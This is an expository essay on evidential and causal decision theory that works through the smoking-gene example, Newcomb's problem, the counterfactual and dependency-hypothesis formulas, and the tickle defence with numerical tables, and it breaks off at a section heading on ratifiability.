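# Causal and correlational beliefs in decision-making: conditioning on an act and intervening to perform it

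## Two ways of supposing an act

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its acts will lead to. The standard method evaluates an act by considering how good each possible outcome would be and how probable that outcome is if the agent performs the act. That "if" has two readings. The agent can treat the act as evidence and ask how probable the outcome is given that evidence, or treat it as a change to the world and ask how probable the outcome would be as a result. The two readings usually give the same probability, which is probably why people rarely notice the ambiguity. When the probabilities differ, the best act can depend on which reading the agent uses. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over which reading a rational agent should use, without reaching agreement.

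### Degrees of belief and expected utility

In this literature, probability means degree of belief, which is how confident an agent is that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed this interpretation in the 1920s, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief*. A person's degrees of belief must be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, so someone who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow must be 30% confident of no rain.

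The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B is true as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual definition:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

Conditioning on A means revising one's beliefs as if one had learned that A occurred. If 20 days in 100 are windy, and 15 of those 20 are also wet, then P(wet | windy) is 15/20, or 75%. An event can be good evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, one should become more confident that the next toss will land heads, though the first toss does not affect the second.

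An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act. Instrumental rationality is the part of rationality that concerns choosing means to one's ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that an agent ought to maximise expected utility.

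The phrase "on the supposition of the act" matters because an act can make an outcome more likely. Consider a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is a waste of effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She ignores that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for this case. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing after a dull week of study is worth 1 to her and failing after one is worth −8; passing after a week of fun is worth 5 and failing after one is worth −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

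Studying is evidence of passing because it helps to cause passing. As long as studious people have no other advantage, the two readings of "if" give the same probabilities, so the 90% and the 20% describe both what studying indicates and what it brings about.

### Seeing a low barometer and making one

A barometer's needle drops before a storm because falling atmospheric pressure both moves the needle and brings on the storm. Pressure is a common cause, meaning a factor that influences two variables and so correlates them, though neither affects the other. The example is common in writing on causation, and is used by Woodward (2007) and by the psychologists Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) in *Seeing Versus Doing*. Someone who sees a low reading should expect bad weather, but pushing the needle down to the same mark by hand should not change their forecast, because the needle's position then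 no longer depends on the pressure.

Someone who sees the needle low should judge the chance of a storm by P(storm | low reading), but someone who pushes it down should use P(storm | do(low reading)). The "do" marks an intervention, in which somebody sets the variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Waldmann and Hagmayer list the conditions a manipulation must meet to count as an intervention. It must force a value on the variable, overriding everything that normally moves it. It must be statistically independent of the other causes of the event being predicted, which rules out pushing the needle only when the sky is already black. And it must not affect that event by any route other than through the variable. They trace the core of the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher's analysis of experiments, in which random assignment cuts the link between a treatment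 and the factors that would otherwise decide who gets it.

People seem to draw this distinction without training. Waldmann and Hagmayer ran four experiments in which participants learned about a causal system only by watching cases, and then made predictions. In one system, substance P in an animal's blood raises the levels of H and X, and X in turn raises S. Each cause always produces its effects, and P is high in half of the animals. If one observes that H is high, P must be high, so X and S must be high too. If one raises H by injection, that reveals nothing about P, so the probability that S is high stays at 50%. Participants had never watched an injection, yet their predictions depended on whether they believed someone had observed the event or produced it.

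Both answers rely on the same observations. A record of how often the four substances occur together is a correlational model, a probability distribution with no information about what causes what. This is enough for the prediction from seeing H, but the 50% for injecting H requires a causal model, which also specifies which variables directly cause which.

The same distinction appears when we only imagine an event. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the reader suppose that Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons succeeded in 1944. We can add this supposition to everything else we believe. Since Hitler did not use nuclear weapons, we then conclude that something must have prevented him, perhaps sabotage. Alternatively, we can ask what would have happened if the attempts had succeeded. We then keep history as it was up to that point, change only what is needed for Germany to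 have the weapons, and work out what follows. In that case, Hitler probably uses them. Philosophers call the first kind of supposition indicative and the second subjunctive. Conditioning is the probabilistic form of indicative supposition. Intervening is one way to make subjunctive supposition precise, though philosophers have proposed others.

### A thousand people and a gene

In the standard example of a choice where this matters, smoking is harmless, and smokers get more cancer only because a certain gene both inclines people to smoke and, separately, gives them cancer. The example is fictional, since smoking does cause lung cancer.

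Suppose that 500 people in a population of 1,000 carry the gene, and that 400 of the carriers and 100 of the non-carriers smoke. Half of the carriers and a tenth of the non-carriers get cancer, whether or not they smoke.

| | Carriers | Others | Everyone | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 400, of whom 200 get cancer | 100, of whom 10 get cancer | 500, of whom 210 get cancer | 42% |
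| Non-smokers | 100, of whom 50 get cancer | 400, of whom 40 get cancer | 500, of whom 90 get cancer | 18% |
| Everyone | 500, of whom 250 get cancer | 500, of whom 50 get cancer | 1,000, of whom 300 get cancer | 30% |

So P(cancer | smoke) is 42% and P(cancer | abstain) is 18%. The gap exists because four in five smokers carry the gene and only one in five non-smokers does, and tobacco contributes nothing to it.

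Suppose a law forces all 1,000 people to smoke. Their genes don't change, so 250 carriers and 50 others get cancer, 300 people in all. If the law instead forced everyone to abstain, the same 300 people would get cancer. P(cancer | do(smoke)) and P(cancer | do(abstain)) are therefore both 30%.

The two calculations for smoking differ only in the weight they put on being a carrier:

- Conditioning: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42
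- Intervening: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

Learning that somebody smokes raises the probability that they carry the gene from 50% to 80%. Making them smoke leaves it at 50%.

Suppose a member of this population knows these figures, doesn't know whether she carries the gene, and has to decide whether to smoke. Cancer would reduce her utility by 100 units, and smoking would increase it by 10.

| | Smoke | Abstain | Higher |
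|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 10 − 0.42 × 100 = −32 | 0 − 0.18 × 100 = −18 | Abstain |
| Intervening | 10 − 0.30 × 100 = −20 | 0 − 0.30 × 100 = −30 | Smoke |

With the intervention figures, smoking comes out ahead by 10 units, the value of its pleasure. This holds at any overall cancer rate, because the rate is the same whether or not the person smokes. With the conditional figures, the probability of cancer is 24 percentage points higher for smoking. Since cancer counts as a loss of 100 units, this lowers the expected value of smoking by 24 units, more than the 10 gained from the pleasure.

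### Two rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that weights outcomes by their probability conditional on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that weights them by what the act would bring about, and ignores what the act merely indicates. With U for utility, and the sums running over the possible outcomes:

- EDT: expected utility of an act = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)
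- CDT: expected utility of an act = Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

In the invented population a follower of EDT abstains and a follower of CDT smokes. (Philosophers have formulated CDT in several ways. The version with interventions is a proposal that Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, credits to Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour. For the smoking case the differences between versions do not matter.)

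Most people will probably think at first that CDT is right here. The woman is certain that smoking will not harm her, so by abstaining she would give up something she enjoys only to avoid a bad sign. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory, Paul Weirich puts the principle in terms of efficacy and auspiciousness: a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

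EDT still has attractions, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out before the problem cases. Conditional probability has a one-line definition, whereas the notion of a cause is obscure enough that Bertrand Russell wanted to expel the word from philosophy. Also, a follower of CDT will sometimes choose an act that she considers worse news than the alternative. In this population, 82% of abstainers stay free of cancer but only 58% of smokers do, so she would rather learn that she was going to abstain, but she still smokes.

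Defenders of EDT can also dispute the example. If she knew that she was a carrier, her chance of cancer would be 50% whatever she did, and conditioning would give −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining. If she knew that she was not a carrier, it would give 0 and −10. Smoking comes out ahead by 10 in both cases, as it does under CDT. A real person would have a good clue, because the gene is supposed to work by producing a desire to smoke, and people can feel their desires. Once she has taken the desire into account, the act gives her no further evidence about her genes, and EDT and CDT recommend the same choice. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire that it assumes. The figures of −32 and −18 hold only for someone without such a clue. That is a strange thing to assume about smokers, and it is one reason why philosophers have relied more on Newcomb's problem,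 a choice between one box and two after a reliable predictor has already filled the opaque one.

### Where the story came from

The gene was once a serious proposal. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to the *British Medical Journal*, Fisher (1957) complained that nobody had ruled out two other explanations of the association between cigarettes and lung cancer: incipient cancer might lead people to smoke, or their genotype might influence both. A year later, in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported on German twins: 24% of identical pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, against 51% of non-identical pairs. This is decent evidence that genes affect smoking, but no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer. On that point, Fisher said only that one would expect groups with different genotypes to differ in cancer rates. Tobacco companies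 also promoted the common-cause explanation, assuming that people who believed it would carry on smoking. But believers who followed EDT and felt no tickle would have had reason to stop.

The hypothesis was rejected in the 1950s, according to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, because lung cancer had become more common within a few decades. Fisher had already replied that he never meant the genotype to explain the rise, only the difference between smokers and non-smokers. A more direct test is to compare people with the same genes. Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues (2017), in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, used records on some 115,000 Nordic twins, with a median follow-up of 28.5 years. In identical pairs where one twin had smoked and the other never had, the smoker's hazard of lung cancer was 5.4 times the co-twin's. If shared genes fully explained the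 link between smoking and lung cancer, the ratio would be about 1. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.1 to 14.0, but it excludes 1. Genes do matter (the same study put the heritability of lung cancer at 0.41 among pairs who currently smoked), but they do not account for the effect of smoking. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Lung cancer* (2026) lists smoking as the primary risk factor.

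### Which number, and whose job it is to supply it

The dispute between EDT and CDT is over which number should guide choice, the 42% or the 30%. Less attention has gone to whether producing that number is a separate task from weighing values.

One can picture a decision procedure as having two parts. A counterfactual module supplies the probability of each outcome on the supposition of each act, and a utility calculation uses those probabilities to weight the values of the outcomes and rank the acts. In the smoking example, either part can change without the other. Suppose a new treatment changes the value of cancer from −100 to −30 and leaves every probability the same. Conditioning now gives −2.6 for smoking and −5.4 for abstaining, intervening gives 1 and −9, and followers of both rules smoke. One could also keep every value the same and replace the probabilities of cancer under conditioning,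 42% and 18%, with those under intervening, 30% for both acts.

Whether the separation holds in general is less clear. If it does, EDT and CDT use the same utility calculation with different modules. Other sources of beliefs can be judged by their accuracy, but a supposition about an act that the agent never performs has no observed outcome to check it against. Perhaps the only test of such a supposition is the quality of the choices it leads to. In that case, nobody can say which module is correct without first saying what the agent values.

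## 1954 to 1990: Newcomb's problem and the split between two rules

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics*, which contains a theory of choice that does without suppositions about acts. The agent lists the possible states of the world, gives each state one probability, and works out what each act would lead to in each state. With the sum running over the states, the expected utility of an act A is

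EU(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A and S).

The calculation for every act uses the same P(S), so it doesn't require a choice between P(S | A) and P(S | do(A)). But this requires restricting what can count as a state, and the dispute between EDT and CDT is largely about how to understand that restriction.

### Savage's tables and Jeffrey's formula

Suppose the states for the student in the previous section are "I pass" and "I fail". Not studying is better by 4 units if she passes and by 6 if she fails, so if the probability of passing is the same for both acts, not studying has the higher expected utility whatever that probability is. Yet she ought to study. Savage's formula works only if the states do not depend on the act.

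She can repair the table by choosing states that already describe how the exam would go under each act. Suppose she divides her confidence like this:

| | Would pass either way (20%) | Would pass only if she studied (70%) | Would fail either way (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Studying gets 0.1 and not studying gets −0.6, the same figures as she got from conditional probabilities.

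Suitable states can be hard to find. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone can take £10 or gamble on a coin toss that pays £20 for heads and nothing for tails. Nobody tosses the coin if she takes the £10. "The coin lands heads" can't be one of her states, because whether it lands heads depends on her choice. "The coin would land heads if somebody tossed it" could be, but then she has to assume there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

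The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the restriction in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by letting the probabilities vary with the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S).

The student can now keep "I pass" and "I fail" as states, because the formula gives passing a weight of 90% in one row and 20% in the other. The gambler can use the outcomes themselves as states. Titelbaum's chapter *Decision Theory* presents this as Jeffrey's improvement on Savage, because Jeffrey's theory also covers states whose probability depends on the act. The agent gets the same answer however she divides up the possibilities, as long as her division settles everything she cares about. She also needs no opinions about causes beyond those already reflected in her conditional probabilities. People now call Jeffrey's formula EDT.

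The restriction on states can require either probabilistic independence, meaning that learning of the act would not change a state's probability, or causal independence, meaning that the act has no influence on the state. The states in the student's repaired table are naturally independent in both senses. Jeffrey's formula corrects for any failure of probabilistic independence, whatever its cause. If the states are already causally independent of the act, this correction may be a mistake.

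### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a choice in which one kind of independence holds without the other, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take one box, and has left it empty if it predicted that she would take two. She knows all of this. Nozick's predictor is a being that has never been wrong about her choices, as far as she knows, and has often been right about other people in this situation.

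| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Jeffrey's formula gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. If the predictor's accuracy is q, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000q and that of taking both is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q, so q only has to exceed 50.05% for EDT to recommend one box.

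The predictor must be accurate for each act separately. Robert Stalnaker, who later proposed the first causal formula, recalled that he saw no puzzle when he first met the problem. He thought that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could reach 90% accuracy by predicting that everyone would. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco quotes this and points out that the usual statement of the problem rules out such a predictor, because the agent must be confident that the predictor was right conditional on one-boxing and also conditional on two-boxing. A predictor that always expects two-boxing is wrong about everyone who takes one box, so it fails the first condition.

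The argument for taking both boxes is that the second row of the table is better by $1,000 in each column, and the agent's choice does not affect which column she is in. An act that is better in every state dominates the alternative, and Savage's method always favours a dominant act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an argument that goes back to Nozick. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to end up with as much money as possible would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million. The agent already knows what the friend would advise, so it is hard to see why she should need to hear it before following it.

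Brian Skyrms pointed out a related oddity in 1982. Suppose that somebody will reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice unless the agent pays $100,000. Once she knew the contents, even a follower of EDT would take both boxes, because her choice would no longer be evidence about what the opaque box contains. Refusing to pay is therefore evidence that she will take both and that the predictor foresaw it, so refusing has an expected value of about $11,000. Paying and then taking one box has an expected value of $890,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays $100,000 to avoid free information about the thing she is trying to find out. This looks bad, although a convinced one-boxer can answer that those who pay end up with more money.

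Nozick wrote that almost everyone found the right choice obvious, but that they split almost evenly over which one was right. Philosophers were still divided in 2020, when 39.0% of professional philosophers surveyed favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking only one, according to Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure as some more ordinary decisions, although some people dismiss it because no such predictor exists. David Lewis pointed out, as did Allan Gibbard and William Harper, that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them. Suppose that a prisoner who confesses gets 5 years if her partner also confesses and none if her partner stays silent. If she stays silent, she gets 8 years if her partner confesses and 1 year if her partner is silent too. Confessing gets her a shorter sentence whatever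 her partner does. But if she is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does, her expected sentence is 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent, so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confessing, because neither prisoner can affect what the other does.

### Formulas for what an act would bring about

Two-boxers needed a formula that would still reward the student for studying but would not reward the agent for a prediction that she cannot change. Stalnaker proposed one in a letter to Lewis in 1972, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Write A □→ S for the counterfactual conditional "if the agent did A, S would be the case". The proposal is to replace the conditional probability with the probability of this conditional:

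EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × U(A and S).

Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), developed the idea and brought it to public notice. They began by observing that a person weighing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if she did it. They called Jeffrey's quantity V, which measures the act's value as news, and their own U, which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

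Let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Because her choice would not move the money, p is the probability that she would find the million if she took one box, and also the probability that she would find it if she took both.

- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

The p terms cancel when one subtracts, and two boxes come out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

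| Credence that the million is there | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

EDT's figure for one box, $990,000, is in the bottom row of this table, and its figure for two boxes, $11,000, is in the top row. CDT compares the acts within a row, while EDT takes the figure for each act from the row that matches what the agent would believe given that act.

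Conditional and causal probabilities can move in opposite directions. In an example of Fusco's, owning a Rolex rather than a Timex is good evidence that someone is rich, but buying a Rolex makes her poorer. Someone who doesn't know how wealthy she is should raise her probability of being rich if she learns that she owns a Rolex, and lower it if she buys one.

The counterfactual formula recommends taking two boxes only if its conditionals are read in the right way. Suppose somebody faced a perfect predictor, took both boxes, and left with $1,000. Would she have been a millionaire if she had taken one box? Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, observes that many people can hear two true answers. On one reading, the predictor would have foreseen the different choice, so she would have got the million. On the other, the prediction would have stayed the same, so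 she would have got nothing. Philosophers call the first reading backtracking, because it reasons back from the act to whatever must have led up to it. An agent who used backtracking conditionals in the formula would get roughly EDT's numbers and take one box. Causal decision theorists therefore need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice influences. To apply the formula on that reading, the agent must already have beliefs about what influences what.

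Skyrms and Lewis put the causal opinions somewhere else. Lewis's version uses dependency hypotheses, each of which says completely how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her available acts. With K for a dependency hypothesis:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K).

P(K) is an ordinary, unconditional credence. Skyrms let K stand for a full specification of the factors that the agent cannot influence, and C for the factors that she may influence:

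EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × U(C and K and A)].

The inner sum is the value of the act within one hypothesis, calculated with ordinary conditional probabilities. The outer sum averages these values over the hypotheses, using weights that don't depend on the act. Jeffrey's theory can use the same partition, with the formula Σ P(K | A) × U(A and K), so the two rules differ only in whether the weight on K is P(K | A) or P(K). In the smoking-gene story, these two weights on being a carrier were 0.8 and 0.5.

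The columns of the student's repaired table were already dependency hypotheses. Newcomb's problem fits the same pattern:

| How the million depends on the choice | Credence | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| There whatever she does | p | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Absent whatever she does | 1 − p | $0 | $1,000 |
| There only if she takes one box | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| There only if she takes both | 0 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

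In the first two rows, taking both boxes is again better by $1,000. The third row shows why some people who accept CDT might still hesitate to do so. If the agent suspects that her choice affects the contents, through a trick or backward causation, she should give that row some credence m. In that row, taking one box is better by $999,000. If the fourth row stays at zero, CDT favors one-boxing as soon as m is more than one in a thousand. Two-boxing is therefore guaranteed to win by $1,000 only if the agent is certain that her choice does not affect the contents. A real person who had watched a predictor succeed a thousand times might reasonably not be certain of this, which may be one reason intuitions about the case are so unreliable.

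Stalnaker's formula fits the picture of a separate counterfactual module quite well, because the module supplies P(A □→ S) and the rest of the calculation stays the same. In Lewis's formula, the causal content lies in the choice of states, and the rest of the calculation uses the agent's ordinary credences. Both formulas imply that the agent should take both boxes, so the choice between them seems to affect only how the calculation is organized. The choice matters more when the question "what would happen if?" has no definite answer.

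### Do counterfactuals have definite answers?

Suppose someone asks $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Taking the bet means losing $99 or $100. Gallow uses this case to show that Stalnaker's formula assumes there is a fact about what would happen if the agent took the bet. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both not true. An agent who is sure of this gives both conditionals a probability of zero. The sum for taking the bet is then zero, the same as for declining it, so the formula permits her to take a bet that is certain to lose her at least $99.

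Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper, avoided the trouble by assuming that there is a definite outcome that would result from each available act. Lewis rejected this assumption. He held instead that the chances of outcomes are definite, where a chance is a probability in the world rather than in somebody's beliefs. For example, it is definite that a fair coin would have a one-half chance of landing heads if the agent took the bet. A dependency hypothesis can then be a list of such conditionals, one for each act, and the bet gets its proper value of −$99.50.

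Howard Sobel and James Joyce assume still less. Joyce asks how likely it is that an additional child, one the reader will never actually have, would grow up to be a dentist. He thinks no number is correct, because the actual facts don't determine one. Sobel and Joyce therefore use a method called imaging. Given an act A and a way W that the world might be, an imaging function returns a probability distribution over what might happen if the agent performed A in W. The agent averages these distributions, weighting each by her credence in W, and uses the average, written P_A, to calculate expected utility.

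| Version | Expected utility of A | What must have a definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker; Gibbard and Harper | Σ P(A □→ O) × U(O) | Which outcome O would follow each act |
| Lewis; Skyrms | Σ P(K) × U(A and K) | What chance each outcome would have under each act |
| Sobel; Joyce | Σ P_A(W) × U(W) | Neither |

Gallow proves that the versions of causal decision theory agree when their assumptions hold. If every act has a definite outcome, and the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, Lewis's formula gives the same values as Stalnaker's. If there are definite chances, and the agent has no special evidence about the future that bypasses them, Sobel's and Joyce's versions agree with Lewis's. In Newcomb's problem all of them recommend taking both boxes, because the choice can't affect whether the money is there. Lewis had misgivings about definite chances, and wrote "let us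 cross that bridge if we come to it" about the possible divergence from Sobel.

A drawback of the third version is that it can leave the imaged probability of an outcome undetermined. Where there are no definite chances, Joyce requires only that this probability be at least the agent's expectation of the chance the outcome would have, and at most one minus her expectation of the chance that it would fail to happen. If she is sure that there is no such chance, as with the dentist, both expectations are zero, so the limits are 0 and 1 and any probability is allowed. A counterfactual module would still have to supply a number, and neither the facts nor this requirement would determine which.

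Philosophers have recently disagreed over whether "causal" is the right word for these theories. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory (CDT) and is better. In one of his cases, an agent wants a window broken and sees someone else's rock already on its way. If she throws too, her rock will knock the other aside and break the window. Suppose the broken window has a value of 10 for her and the effort of throwing has a value of −1. If each act is valued by its effects, throwing gets 9 and doing nothing gets 0. Under a counterfactual rule, throwing gets 9 and doing nothing gets 10, since the window breaks either way. The counterfactual rule is clearly right. Gallow replies that the founders of CDT all accepted counterfactual formulations, and that they had in mind influence over whether something happens. Her throw would cause the breakage,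 but it has no influence over whether the window breaks. On this reading, Hedden's objection is mainly to the name and to some careless slogans about choosing the act with the best effects.

### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The most common objection to CDT is that its followers end up with less money in Newcomb's problem. Suppose 1,000 people face the 99% accurate predictor and half of them take one box.

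| | Million in the box | Box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 take one box | 495 get $1,000,000 | 5 get $0 | $990,000 |
| 500 take two boxes | 5 get $1,001,000 | 495 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The averages equal EDT's expected utilities. Nobody disputes that one-boxers end up richer, but people disagree about whether this is evidence that they chose well.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. For 495 of the 500, no million was available, and their choice determined only whether they collected the $1,000. One should read down a column of the table to compare people who faced the same boxes. Two-boxers did better by $1,000 whether the box held the million or was empty. Lewis says the predictor "pre-rewarded" the one-boxers. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, develops a similar thought into a theory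 of rational choice, in which the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person's choices create in the long run. By that standard, each two-boxer adds $1,000 to what she was already going to get, while each one-boxer adds nothing.

Two-boxers sometimes support this reply with a comparison to air travel. People in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. The comparison is weaker than it looks because passengers already know roughly how much money they have, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem has no independent information about what is in the box. Buying the ticket therefore gives passengers no evidence that they are wealthy, and EDT doesn't recommend buying it either.

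Lewis did not claim that his reply should convince a one-boxer. His reason came from asking whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this against EDT, he considered a predictor that announces it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. The agent is sure that the predictor is accurate. EDT favours one box when the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given two by more than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of the million.

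- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the million goes to predicted one-boxers. One-boxing is then strong evidence of the million, so by EDT it is the rational choice.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the million goes to predicted two-boxers. Two-boxing is then the rational choice.
- If the two are tied, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so they are not tied.

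All three possibilities are contradictory, so no predictor could carry out the announced policy. A follower of EDT can never knowingly face a predictor that rewards EDT-irrational choices, because the knowledge would make those choices rational by her standard. She can therefore still say that foreseeable poverty is a sign of a bad choice, and a follower of CDT can still deny it. Lewis called this a standoff. Adam Bales defends the same conclusion in *Richness and rationality* against philosophers who think the argument from riches decisively undermines CDT.

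This argument does seem to end in the standoff. Two-boxers reject average winnings as the measure of a choice because it compares people whose boxes had different contents, while one-boxers see no reason to hold the contents fixed by comparing people only within a column. The argument does establish that being the sort of person who takes one box is an advantage. CDT can accept this. If the agent could train herself to be a one-boxer before the predictor examined her, CDT would recommend the training because it would help to cause the prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate the disposition but irrational to perform the act it later produces. Many people find this combination uncomfortable, but it is consistent, since the two evaluations concern choices made at different times with different consequences.

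### Eells's defence of EDT

Another response is to deny that EDT recommends taking one box. Ellery Eells, who gave the most thorough version of the tickle defence, claims in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that EDT prescribes the same acts as dominance and CDT in the supposed counterexamples. If he is right, a decision theory can do without causal notions.

As Armendt (1988) reports it in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, the defence starts from the premise that a rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows this. A common cause such as a gene can therefore affect her choice only by affecting her beliefs and desires. She also knows what her beliefs and desires are, so the act can tell her nothing more about the gene.

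One can check this for smoking by adding a desire to the population of 1,000 from the previous section. Suppose that all 500 carriers feel a desire to smoke, that 125 of the 500 non-carriers feel it too, and that four in five of those who feel it give in. Nobody else smokes. The totals for smokers and non-smokers are the same as before. Among the 625 people who feel the desire, the figures are:

| | Carriers | Others | Share who are carriers | Cancer rate |
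|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 400 | 100 | 80% | 42% |
| Abstain | 100 | 25 | 80% | 42% |

Only 18% of abstainers in the whole population get cancer, but most of them never felt the desire to smoke, and none of those without it carry the gene. A woman who notices the desire in herself belongs with the 625. Her risk is 42% whether she smokes or not, so abstaining would give her no evidence of a lower risk. EDT now assigns −32 to smoking and −42 to abstaining, so it recommends smoking by 10 units, the same margin as CDT.

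This seems to be a good answer to the medical cases as philosophers usually tell them, but it requires that the gene work only through something the agent can notice. If the gene also weakened people's resistance to the desire, carriers would give in more often than non-carriers with the same desire, and giving in would again be evidence of the gene. It would also be evidence for an agent who is unsure what she wants until she sees what she does. Under EDT, such people should still abstain, even though abstaining has no effect on their health.

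Eells's original argument also assumed that two effects of a common cause are independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. Eells and Sober (1986) drop this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*. They argue that EDT needs to presuppose something about the nature of rational deliberation, not about the nature of causality.

Newcomb's problem is harder for the defence, because its success depends on how the predictor works. Suppose 1,000 people at first feel inclined to take one box, and 900 do so while 100 change their minds and take both. A predictor that reads only the inclination puts the million in all 1,000 boxes. Someone who notices this inclination in herself can then be certain of the million whichever act she chooses. The defence works in this case, because EDT gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two.

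Now suppose that the predictor also foresees whether people will follow their inclination, and is right about 99% of those who do and 99% of those who don't. It puts the million in the boxes of 891 of the 900 who follow their inclination and 1 of the 100 who don't. Given the inclination, the probability of the million is 99% for someone who takes one box and 1% for someone who takes both. The expected payoffs under EDT are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same as if the agent didn't know her inclination. Both kinds of predictor can have an impressive record if most people follow their inclinations, so the agent can't tell from the record alone which kind she is facing.

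A defender can answer that changing one's mind must also have a cause, perhaps a second thought about the extra $1,000, and that the agent can notice this too. But the predictor may have foreseen the second thought and whether she will act on it, so she has to keep examining her own thinking until her act would reveal nothing more. By then she will know what she is going to do. Lewis discussed a similar point in his paper on riches. An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the probability of the million given one-boxing is undefined, and she is no longer deliberating. The defence needs a stage at which the agent knows enough about herself to remove the correlation but is still undecided.

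Whether there is such a stage depends on how deliberation works, and philosophers have built formal models in which an agent adjusts her probabilities for her own acts as she thinks. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes that such models have been used to argue against the tickle defence, but argues that, on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, the defence works for some deliberative processes. He describes his proposal as modest. It would show that some deliberators can break the correlation by introspection, which is weaker than Eells's claim that rational agents in general do so.

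### Ratifiability and unstable choices

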